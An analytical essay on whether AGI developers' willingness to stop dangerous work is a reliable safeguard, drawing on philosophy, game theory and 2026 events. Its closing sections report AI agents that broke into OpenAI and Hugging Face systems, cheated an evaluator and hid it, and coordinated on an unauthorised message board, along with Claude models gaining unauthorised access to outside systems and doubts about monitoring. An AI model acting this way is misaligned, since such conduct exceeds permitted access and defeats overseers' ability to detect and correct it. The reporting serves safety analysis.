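# Would an AGI developer stop if the work turned harmful, and is that willingness a safeguard?

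## The claim "I would stop", and what would make it a safeguard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The term is about twenty years old. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace credits it to Ben Goertzel, a cognitive scientist who has spent his career trying to build such a system, and says most people take it to mean a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human. A system far more capable than any person is usually called a superintelligence, and it may follow AGI quickly. In Shapira's 2026 podcast interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel estimated that AGI would arrive in about 2029 and clearly superhuman systems six to twelve months later.

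A few companies do most of the leading AI work. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. They train very large neural networks on text and other data, test the results and sell access to them. Developers at such a company range from the staff researcher who designs a training method to the chief executive who pays for it, and they differ a good deal in what they could stop.

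The harms at issue are large. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an international agreement to halt dangerous AI research. The harms they list are human extinction caused by misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability, and misuse by malicious people. A misaligned system has aims that differ from those its makers intended.

People who build AI often say they would stop if they saw their work leading to this kind of harm. AI companies have written related conditions into published policies called safety frameworks, and in autumn 2026 several company heads spoke in favour of agreed limits. If the right people really would stop, their willingness offers some protection that doesn't depend on laws or inspectors. How much protection it offers depends on exactly what they have said and what would then have to happen for the work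 to stop.

### Joy's statement

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the claim one of its best-known forms. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves, and because individuals with the right knowledge could misuse them without large facilities or rare materials. Near the end he turned to his own work, making software more reliable, which he had always believed made the world safer. If he came to believe the opposite, he wrote, "then I would be morally obligated to stop this work", and he could now imagine such a day.

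Joy wrote that he had never had the feeling of designing an intelligent machine, so this was not the pledge of a man building AGI. He worried that his tools might help other people build the technology that replaced the human species. He also said only that he would have a duty to stop, which left open whether he would do so. He tied the duty to a change in his own beliefs and did not say what evidence would change them. He was already "very uncomfortable" about where computing might lead, and he was still at work. That was not hypocritical, since discomfort falls short of a conclusion, but a reader of the essay could not have told how bad things would have to look before Joy stopped.

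Joy proposed relinquishment as the remedy, rather than his own conscience. He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He wanted this backed by verification, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct modeled on the Hippocratic oath and be ready to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost". He thought scientists were bad at seeing consequences while in "the rapture of discovery", and that the builders of the atomic bomb had carried on after Germany's surrender mostly because the project had momentum. He also noted that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely. Each of these three points is a reason to doubt that one engineer's resolve, including Joy's, would be enough.

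### "Mostly harmless"

Ten years later, *Advice for AI makers* discussed the same question. It is a 2010 thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. The poster had a friend who was about to take up AI programming and wanted tips on making the result safer. The poster agreed that "Don't do it" was good advice but thought the friend was unlikely to take it. The friend argued that he would make so little difference to the field that he would create very little risk.

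The commenters soon raised a harder case. Goertzel was then director of research at the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky had co-founded, which later became MIRI. According to one commenter, Goertzel was also helping a colleague, Hugo de Garis, build an AI at Xiamen University with Chinese government money. The commenter wondered how the institute could talk anyone else out of an AGI project while a senior member of its own staff was working on one for a government.

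Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was "mostly harmless". Someone asked how much of this was perceived impotence and how much was a roughly sane way of thinking. Yudkowsky answered, "Wholly perceived impotence." He was relying on Goertzel to fail, and gave no weight to the chance that Goertzel would see trouble coming and hold back. Another participant objected that a man could be harmless in this sense and still be a poor choice to direct research at an institute devoted to the danger. The participant added that the institute now had to convince outsiders that it was harmless itself.

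The thread did not give Goertzel's side in full. He has explained that his job title came with the institute's seed funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and that he never directed any of the institute's other research. In an essay he wrote in October 2010, which appeared on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. But he rejected the "Scary Idea" that anyone who builds AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

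Goertzel could find no careful argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself, which runs roughly as follows. Few of all possible minds would be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them is not enough. An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very fast and become impossible to stop. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, such a runaway will probably produce something with no respect for human life. Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed constantly and survived. He thought a runaway was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress toward that level to be gradual enough for people to learn along the way.

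Goertzel proposed that researchers build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and work out a theory. Humanity could then decide together what to do, and he listed a pause in AGI development as one option. He argued that refusing to build AGI would also have victims, because people die every day of diseases it might cure. He still took delay seriously. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) explored a mildly superhuman system that would hold back anything more powerful until people understood it better. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) looked for a middle course between tightly restricting AGI development and pursuing it recklessly.

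So Goertzel does not rule out stopping. But in his plan the decision to pause belongs to humanity, and he does not expect humanity to make it. In 2010 he said that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he did with his career and whatever Bill Joy wrote. By 2026 his answer had hardened. Shapira asked him to imagine a dial that could speed up or slow down every AI group in the world. Goertzel chose to speed them up, because he expected to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and to do so even if everyone went twice as fast. His team does rein in and reboot experimental agents that misbehave, but switching off a running program is different from halting the line of work that produced it. He also said his projects had not yet reached the point of trading capability for safety.

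Yudkowsky's record has a similar complication. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalled in 2025 that Yudkowsky visited his New York company, Webmind, in 2000 to suggest that it might stop trying to build AGI. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was designing for building one. Goertzel is an opponent, but his recollection fits what he told Shapira about those years, when Yudkowsky believed that only he knew how to build AGI safely. Each man could think that the world would be better off if others held back, and each had a reason, possibly an honest one, for treating his own project as an exception. Developers decide whether to stop based on what they believe, so someone who believes that his own version is the safe one may be perfectly willing to stop but never see a reason to.

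### What counts as a safeguard

Webmind, which had up to 130 employees according to a commenter in the *Advice for AI makers* thread, stopped when it ran out of money in the dot-com crash. If its work was dangerous, the crash made the world safer, but it wasn't a safeguard because nobody could have counted on it happening.

A safeguard is something that lowers the chance of harm and that others have good reason to rely on. The brake that catches a falling lift is a safeguard because it works and inspectors test it, which gives passengers good reason to trust it. A working brake that nobody has tested may also save the passengers, but they would be unwise to rely on it by loading the lift more heavily.

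This definition leaves open whether a developer who says "I would stop" is sincere, whether the willingness would prevent the harm, and whether other people can rely on it. These questions are easily confused. A junior researcher may be sincere and resign on the day the danger appears, only for a colleague to take over the work. An executive may be insincere and still halt a project for fear of lawsuits. A third developer may be both sincere and able to halt the work, but the public cannot tell that person from a good talker. One commenter in the thread joked grimly about a test that would not depend on the programmer's word, in which the AI could trigger a device that would kill him. If he broke into a cold sweat at every test run, the commenter thought, everyone else would probably be all right.

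### Four conditions and a worked example

Suppose a developer who says "I would stop" is sincere, and the work is on a harmful path, meaning that it will probably cause grave harm if it continues, whether or not anyone has noticed. The developer's willingness to stop will prevent that harm only if four things go right.

1. The developer notices the danger while stopping would still help.
2. The developer follows through, and does what he or she intended.
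3. The developer has the power to halt the work, which is more than the power to leave it.
4. Others do not undo the halt by restarting the project or by building the same thing elsewhere.

Joy's remarks about the rapture of discovery bear on whether a developer would notice the harm. On follow-through, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* by Yudkowsky, who had once been in a hurry to build AGI himself, describes "a huge reluctance to say 'Stop'" among AGI builders. He attributed it largely to the status a person loses by admitting to being unready to write code. Those who had raised venture capital by promising returns in five years had a further reason to keep going. A researcher and a chief executive also differ in their power to stop the work. On whether a halt would last, Goertzel told Big Think that if the United States gave up research on superhuman intelligence, China would continue,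 and if China gave up, others would. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute and on the other side of the argument, shared some of this pessimism. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins from his list of points on which the two seemed to agree, including that humans are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

Some numbers show how the conditions combine. They are invented, and only the arithmetic matters. Let the chance of noticing in time be 0.6. Given that the developer notices, let the chance of follow-through be 0.6. Given both, let the chance of having enough power to halt the work be 0.7, and given all of that, let the chance that the halt holds be 0.4. Then

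0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10.

In 1,000 such cases, 600 developers notice the harm in time, 360 of them act, 252 bring the work to a halt, and in about 100 cases the halt holds and prevents the harm. None of these rates is outlandish, and the developer was sincere in all 1,000 cases. Better character would help less than one might hope, because even if everyone who notices also acts, the chance of preventing the harm rises only from about 0.10 to about 0.17. Doubling the chance that the halt holds, from 0.4 to 0.8, raises it slightly more, to about 0.20.

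Each figure has to be conditional on the ones before it, because the conditions tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all dangers are blatant and half are subtle. For a blatant danger the four chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, since it is easy to see, hard to ignore and likely to frighten competitors too. For a subtle one they are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. The averages are again 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and multiplying them gives 0.10 as before. But the chance that all four conditions hold is about 0.40 for blatant dangers and under 0.01 for subtle ones, or 0.21 overall. Willingness to stop may therefore be worth more than the product of the averages implies, with nearly all of its value in cases where the danger is plain to everyone.

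Even a one-in-ten chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth having. If the work carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe (another invented figure), a willingness to stop that prevents a tenth of catastrophes lowers the risk to 18 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reduction saves 160 million lives in expectation. But the willingness becomes a problem when people treat it as a substitute for stronger protection. Suppose a government could set up inspections that would prevent three catastrophes in ten, but decides not to because the developers seem decent. The risk then stays at 18 per cent. Inspections alone would have lowered it to 14 per cent, and inspections combined with the developers' willingness to stop would have lowered it to just under 13 per cent, if the two worked independently.

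## What a statement of intention tells other people

A government that skips inspections because the developers seem decent is relying partly on what they have said about themselves. How much it can learn from "I would stop" depends first on what the speaker means. People say this to express an intention, make a prediction, give a promise, or describe a commitment they can no longer easily escape.

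### Intention, prediction, promise, commitment

A developer who has decided to stop if the work proves harmful has an intention, while one who concludes from her own record and from how others behaved in her position that she would probably stop has made a prediction. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) separates the two by the reasons that bear on them. A player who predicts that she will lose a match looks for whatever makes losing likely, as she would when predicting someone else's loss, while a player who decides to lose, perhaps for a bribe, considers what losing would bring her. Similarly, "I would stop, because going on would be monstrous" gives a reason for stopping but is poor evidence that the speaker will stop, since someone who later carries on could have said it just as truly. "I would stop, because I have already walked away from two profitable projects" is better evidence.

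If a developer promises someone that she will stop and then goes on, that person has grounds for complaint. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that people who promise to do something express that they have resolved to do it, and that the duty to keep the promise comes from the state of mind they express. Most other theories trace the duty to something outside that state of mind. On any of these theories, the developer can still break her promise. A developer who says "I would stop" in an interview has seldom promised anything to anyone in particular, though listeners may hear it as a promise.

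A binding commitment changes what the developer can do later, or what it will cost her. She might give an outside board the power to cut off her project's computers, or sign a contract to forfeit her shares if she continues after the board tells her to stop. Outsiders then have less need to judge her character.

### The toxin puzzle

Intending to stop may be harder than it looks, even though it takes no resources or help, because there are things a person cannot intend even for a million dollars. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money,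 which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, so the offer seems generous. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. At midnight you can foresee this, so you expect not to drink, which means you don't intend to. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" won't create the intention. Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. We can't intend something just because intending it would benefit us, much as we can't believe something just because believing it would benefit us.

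Unlike someone deciding whether to drink Kavka's toxin, a developer who sees a catastrophe coming usually has an excellent reason to stop. She can intend to stop as easily as people intend to leave a building if it catches fire. Her case changes if she is convinced that competitors would finish the same system a few months later. Stopping would then mean losing the company and, as she sees it, saving nobody. The intention would still help her today by reassuring recruits, regulators and perhaps herself. But if she expects to have no reason to act on it, then on Kavka's account she can't form the intention, unless she would refuse to take part in a catastrophe even where refusing did not prevent it. Anyone judging her sincerity should therefore ask what she thinks a halt would achieve.

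Some philosophers think a rational person could earn the million. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent of them. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy attributes the "rationalist solution" partly to Gauthier. According to this solution, it is rational to drink the toxin because it was rational to form the intention to drink it. A developer who reasoned this way would stop because it had been rational to form the intention to stop, even if stopping now seemed pointless. Levy argues that the solution fails. Even if it succeeded, outsiders could not tell which developers reason this way.

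Outsiders also lack the scanner that lets the billionaire pay only for a real intention, so a developer can get most of the benefits of seeming willing to stop without being willing. In Kavka's story, your son suggests arranging a penalty for not drinking, such as signing away everything you own to the political party you like least, but your lawyer daughter finds that the billionaire's contract rules this out. A developer, however, is free to give herself a reason to stop.

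### Could stop, but would not

Some developers defend starting a risky project by saying they can always stop later. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about a case with the same structure. Holly Smith gave the first version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the best-known use of it in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a student who asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and does the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a mediocre reader and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't do the review, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to do the review, but she would not do it if she agreed to.

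Possibilists say Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say she ought to decline, because of what would follow if she agreed. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's view that we should judge options "in terms of what agents would do were they to adopt them". They also held that, if we are asking about the whole course of action, she ought to agree and then write. This sounds like a contradiction, because she can't both decline and agree. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer that she ought to decline only because she would not write. If she did agree and write, that reason would no longer apply, and she would have done everything she ought to do.

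Suppose a developer is deciding whether to start a project that will become dangerous after two years. The best course is to start, learn what is safe to learn, and halt. The next best is not to start, and the worst is to start and carry on. If she would carry on, an actualist will tell her not to start, even if she is able to halt. Suppose, for illustration, that the three outcomes have values of 10, 0 and −100, in that order. If she will halt with probability *p*, the expected value of starting is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*). This is above zero only if *p* is greater than about 0.91, so with these values a developer who is 80 per cent sure she will halt should not start.

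Possibilists raise the serious objection that actualism lets people off too lightly. It frees Procrastinate from a duty to help her student merely because she is unreliable. But possibilism can be lenient too. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow. He will give it, though, only if he spends the evening reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which bores him. Possibilism permits him to play, since he could still give the money tomorrow, whereas actualism requires him to read. A developer may be in Andy's position if she would stop only after preparing to, say by writing down the danger signs in advance and letting someone else check for them. Being able, in principle, to stop without these preparations would not excuse her from making them.

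Outsiders don't need to settle the dispute. If a friend asks whether to take on a task that she will certainly neglect, a possibilist can agree that you should advise her to decline, while still holding that her real duty is to accept the task and do it. A regulator or investor deciding whether to let a project begin is in the adviser's position, and should go by what the developer would do if the work turned harmful.

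### Resolving against the evidence

All this may seem unfair to people who mean what they say. Someone giving up gambling knows that most such resolutions fail, and we don't usually tell her not to make one. Berislav Marušić defends her in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), and he explained the argument to Richard Marshall in *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*. Suppose you promise to do something difficult, and the evidence suggests a good chance that you won't. Your promise seems insincere if you believe the evidence, but you seem irrational if you believe you will succeed.

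Marušić answers that when an action is up to you, you should settle whether you will do it by asking whether it is worth doing. You may then believe that you will do it, even though an observer with the same evidence would doubt it. He thinks that treating your own future choice as something to forecast denies that it is yours, and he compares this to what Sartre called bad faith. He still thinks you should use your record to judge how hard the task will be and prepare accordingly. He also objects to promising only to try. *Promising to Try* (2015) argues that if trying includes resisting the temptation, you have made the same risky promise, and if it doesn't, you have hardly committed yourself to anything. "We would make every effort to stop" is open to the same objection.

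He illustrates the limits of the idea with a marathon whose places go by lottery. You have an 80 per cent chance of a place and, if you get one, an 80 per cent chance of running. A spectator betting on whether you will run would multiply the two and get 64 per cent, but you can decide only whether to run if you get a place. When a staff researcher says "I would stop this project", whether she would press for a halt is up to her. Whether the company would agree is more like the lottery, and her resolve gives her no special authority to say what it would do.

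Even if Marušić is right about the developer's confidence in herself, an official shouldn't simply share it. Marušić thinks that someone who receives a promise can sometimes believe it because she trusts the speaker, without treating the promise as evidence. But he is thinking chiefly of close relationships, and he says that we must still consider whether the speaker is trustworthy. That seems to require looking at her honesty and her record, which are evidence. Someone who trusts a friend's promise also mostly risks her own disappointment, while an official who waives inspections because a developer has given her word risks the lives of other people, most of whom have never met the developer. The official should therefore judge by the evidence, like the spectator with a bet to place.

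### How much a cheap statement can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studied a speaker who knows something and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. For example, suppose a regulator wants the strictness of supervision to match a project's danger, where both are measured from 0 to 1 and every level of danger is equally likely. The developer knows the danger and wants supervision set 0.1 below it. The regulator can't trust an exact figure from her, because she would understate it, but he can trust a rough report. Suppose she says "low" for any danger below 0.7 and "high" for any above, and he sets supervision at the midpoints of those ranges, 0.35 and 0.85. At a danger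 of exactly 0.7 she wants supervision of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Below that point she prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so she has no reason to lie. If she wants supervision looser by 0.25 or more, no arrangement like this works, and he learns nothing from her.

Developers share some of the public's interests, since a catastrophe could kill them too. But most developers want the public to trust that they would stop, whether or not they actually would, so nearly all of them will say they would.

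Bayes' rule shows how little a listener then learns. The following figures are invented. Suppose 30 per cent of developers would halt if they saw that their work was on a harmful path. Of those who would halt, 95 per cent say so. Of those who would not, 80 per cent also say so, some because they are lying and more, perhaps, because they misjudge themselves. The chance that a developer who says "I would stop" really would is

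(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34.

Out of 1,000 developers, 845 make the statement and 285 of those would halt, so hearing it raises a listener's confidence that the developer would halt from 30 per cent to 34. Hearing it again adds almost nothing, because anyone who has said it once will repeat it. A refusal is much more informative, because 155 developers decline and 15 of them would halt, which lowers the listener's confidence to about 10 per cent.

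Now suppose some developers do something costly, such as giving an outside body the power to suspend their project. Half of those who would halt do this, and a tenth of those who wouldn't. Then

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

The act is much more informative than the statement because developers who would halt are five times as likely to do it as those who wouldn't, but only about 1.2 times as likely to make the statement. It is still far from proof, since 70 of the 220 developers who do it would carry on if they could. Not doing it doesn't prove bad faith either, because about 19 per cent of the other 780 would halt.

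### What makes a signal costly in the right way

A costly signal is an act that is easier for someone who means what she says than for someone who doesn't. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI, using the four types from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, such as a promise to test its models. It pays sunk costs when it spends money at the start, for example on large testing facilities. Installment costs come later, as with continuing checks on how a data center uses its chips. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the company can recover them through its later behavior. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

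Spending money does not by itself show good intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that sunk and installment costs would do little, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from being believed, and so would pay just as much. Their argument is about states, but it also applies to companies. Suppose public trust is worth 10 to any developer, and a developer who would ignore the danger expects to gain another 20 by carrying on. An upfront expense of 8 would deter neither kind of developer from seeking that trust, and an expense of 15 would deter only the honest one. A deposit of 25, forfeited if the developer carries on despite the danger, would work better, because the honest developer would stop and get it back, while the other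 would lose more by carrying on than by stopping. Patell and Guest think such escrow arrangements are among the more promising signals, though they warn that the gains from powerful AI could exceed any deposit. Someone would also have to judge whether the danger had arrived.

CSET's case study of language models contrasted OpenAI, which published a "system card" describing GPT-4's risks and testing alongside the model, with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report treated Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible. The delay certainly cost more than a document. But a reputation for caution is valuable to an AI company whatever it plans to do later, which is the weakness Patell and Guest find in costs of this type.

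A delayed release is also mainly evidence of how a developer handles releases. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) says that a central difficulty is making sure a signal reflects what it is supposed to show. The same difficulty arises in a larger case from April 2026. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too capable at cyberattacks for a broad release and gave access only to selected technology partners, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. That is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some sales for security, but weaker evidence that it would halt development, since it had already built the model.

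### Whether reputation makes talk expensive

Even a public statement carries some risk for the person who makes it. A chief executive who says publicly that she would stop, and then doesn't, will look like a liar to employees, customers and legislators. Companies plainly care about this. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*. She later said that the paper's more favourable treatment of Anthropic enraged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By the time she said this, Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and had lost her own seat, so hers is one side of the dispute, but it still suggests that OpenAI's reputation mattered to the people involved.

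Reputation could help in two ways. It might deter insincere developers from saying they would stop. If only 40 per cent of those who would not halt said they would, the statement would raise confidence from 30 per cent to about 50. Or it might change what developers do. In the first example, 560 developers say they would stop but would carry on. If one in ten of them halted to avoid disgrace, 341 of the 845 who make the statement would halt, or about 40 per cent. Both gains are worthwhile, and a developer who makes her statement in public deserves more credit than one who makes it in private.

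But the penalty has to be large enough, and it may be smallest when it is most needed. Patell and Guest point out that reputation restrains a state because it will need other states again, and that a state with overwhelming power might not need them. A company on the verge of AGI could likewise expect to need its critics less. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the country gained by it. Shareholders may be just as unwilling to punish a company that continues the work and prospers. Toner and Tasha McCauley, both former OpenAI directors, concluded from their time there that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The person who gave the assurance may also have changed her mind or left by the time it matters, and her successor may feel little shame about breaking it.

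Shame also requires that other people can tell when someone has broken her word. "We will stop training if an outside laboratory finds that the model can do this" gives critics something to check. "We would stop if it became too dangerous" leaves the speaker to decide what counts as too dangerous, usually on evidence that only her company has. Joy's statement in *Wired* was just as vague, so his readers could not have shown that he had broken his word even if he had continued his work for another twenty years.

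## Whether the developer would see the harm in time

The change of belief that would have obliged Joy to stop can come too late, or never. A developer may be sincere, resolute and in full control of her company, and still finish the work without breaking her word, because nothing she saw along the way looked like the danger she had in mind.

### Early ignorance and late expense

David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the harm is plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law, but it had no figures on road deaths and smog to justify one.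 By 1970 it had the figures, but a ban would have been much harder to introduce because residents drove to work.

Stopping an AI project in its first months means losing some salaries and some pride. Later, it also affects customers, employees who own shares, and contracts for computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which commit it for years.

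With most technologies, people can still correct a harm they notice late, though it does more damage in the meantime. Governments took decades to get lead out of petrol, but they did it. If the harm is a misaligned superintelligence, late correction may be impossible, because nobody may be left in a position to make it. In the worst cases, a developer who relies on seeing the harm itself would see it too late.

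Collingridge recommended choosing technologies, and ways of introducing them, that people could easily correct after finding a mistake. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. On this view, if a developer says she would stop, we should ask how hard it will be to stop in two years and what she is doing to limit that difficulty.

### Paths with no obvious place to stop

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that the harm becomes plain at some point. If the harm grows gradually, there may be no single step that looks like the one to stop at. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has a thousand settings above zero, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he can move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never go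 back down. Each move seems to add no pain, so he keeps moving up. In the end he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero.

A developer can likewise take on a large risk through steps that each seem acceptable. As an invented example, suppose she would refuse to build any model with a 1 per cent or greater chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new model has a 0.5 per cent chance. She would never refuse a model, yet over fifty models the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent.

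Gradual progress can also help, as Goertzel hoped. But people will learn from weak systems only if those systems produce evidence of what stronger ones will do and somebody recognizes it as evidence.

### What developers picture when they look ahead

Whether anybody sees the harm in time depends partly on what developers think about while they work. *Bright and Dark Imagining*, a study by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues in the *Academy of Management Journal*, draws on interviews with five executives and 64 people who were building AI. Lydia Hagtvedt held the interviews, about an hour each, in 2018 and 2019. She found people by writing to AI organisations and to people who had recently published papers, then asked each person for introductions to others. Two team members who were new to the material separately coded the transcripts for passages about moral issues, and the team grouped the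 codes into broader themes. None of the organisations had an established way of dealing with the consequences of its AI, so the people interviewed had to work it out for themselves.

Surprises prompted the interviewees to think about the future, and the kind of surprise affected what they imagined. Technical surprises were common and mostly delightful. One man had built a network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target, and found that it had also sorted the drugs into groups, which he hadn't asked for. Experiences like his encouraged what Hagtvedt and colleagues call bright imagining, in which people pictured large benefits and placed the harms far in the future or blamed them on users. Surprises from outside the technical work were rarer and tended to come later. For instance, a man building a healthcare robot saw fear in users' eyes when he first tested it on them. These surprises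 led to dark imagining, in which people pictured particular harms, felt responsible for them and built limits into the design. About half of the interviewees engaged mainly in bright imagining and about 30 per cent mainly in dark.

The bright imaginers acknowledged moral concerns but left them to regulators, ethicists and managers, or to general safeguards they could add at the beginning or end of a project. One wondered about a "big red button" to push when things went wrong. Keeping the safeguards separate made them feel freer to develop their ideas. The button is a mechanical version of a willingness to stop, and here the idea of it seems to have helped people think less about harm in the meantime. Another man said he didn't feel very guilty about lost jobs, because AI would displace only a tiny percentage of workers each year. He compared this to the story, usually told as a warning,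 of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

The study can't show how often either habit of mind leads to correct predictions. It relies on what people recalled, and cheerful people may be more likely to remember pleasant surprises. Many participants were also building systems like fraud detectors and shopping recommendations, some years before ChatGPT. Still, even when participants imagined bad outcomes, they typically dismissed extreme scenarios and thought about harms specific to their own projects, which is a reason to doubt that worriers will catch the largest dangers.

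### Odd traffic in May

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of a UN panel's brief, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The traffic was part of a serious problem. Between May and July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The brief on the incident was the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established.

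Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the break-in lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a message board nobody had authorised. Citing the investigation, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that about 1,200 agents found the board, 700 of them joined the attack, and the board collected over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents had mostly stopped by the time anyone shut them out.

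The danger is easier to see in hindsight than it was for the engineers at the time. Large computer systems produce odd traffic all the time, and the agents on the board were a small fraction of those OpenAI was testing. An employee who had firmly resolved to stop if agents began to slip out of control would have had little reason in May to think this was happening. OpenAI paused in August because of the audit, not the traffic. A developer who means to stop will usually have to notice the danger in conditions like these.

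OpenAI published a technical report, and Mowshowitz credits it with some good practical steps on supervision and incident response. He also complains that OpenAI reflected very little on its decisions and its safety culture. Without that reflection, outsiders don't know why people misread the first sign and can't judge whether those people would read the next one better. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable systems.

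Anthropic took longer to find one of its own incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it only in August, while compiling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would have needed about 77 working years, so Anthropic now depends on its own AI to detect such incidents.

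### When the tests find nothing

A company can test its models for dangerous behaviour before an incident occurs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic had trained them well or could contain them. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal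 version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

A developer waiting for a warning has cause to worry, because each more capable model weakens the main reason for thinking the risk is low. If her methods might miss a higher risk, she learns little when they don't detect one.

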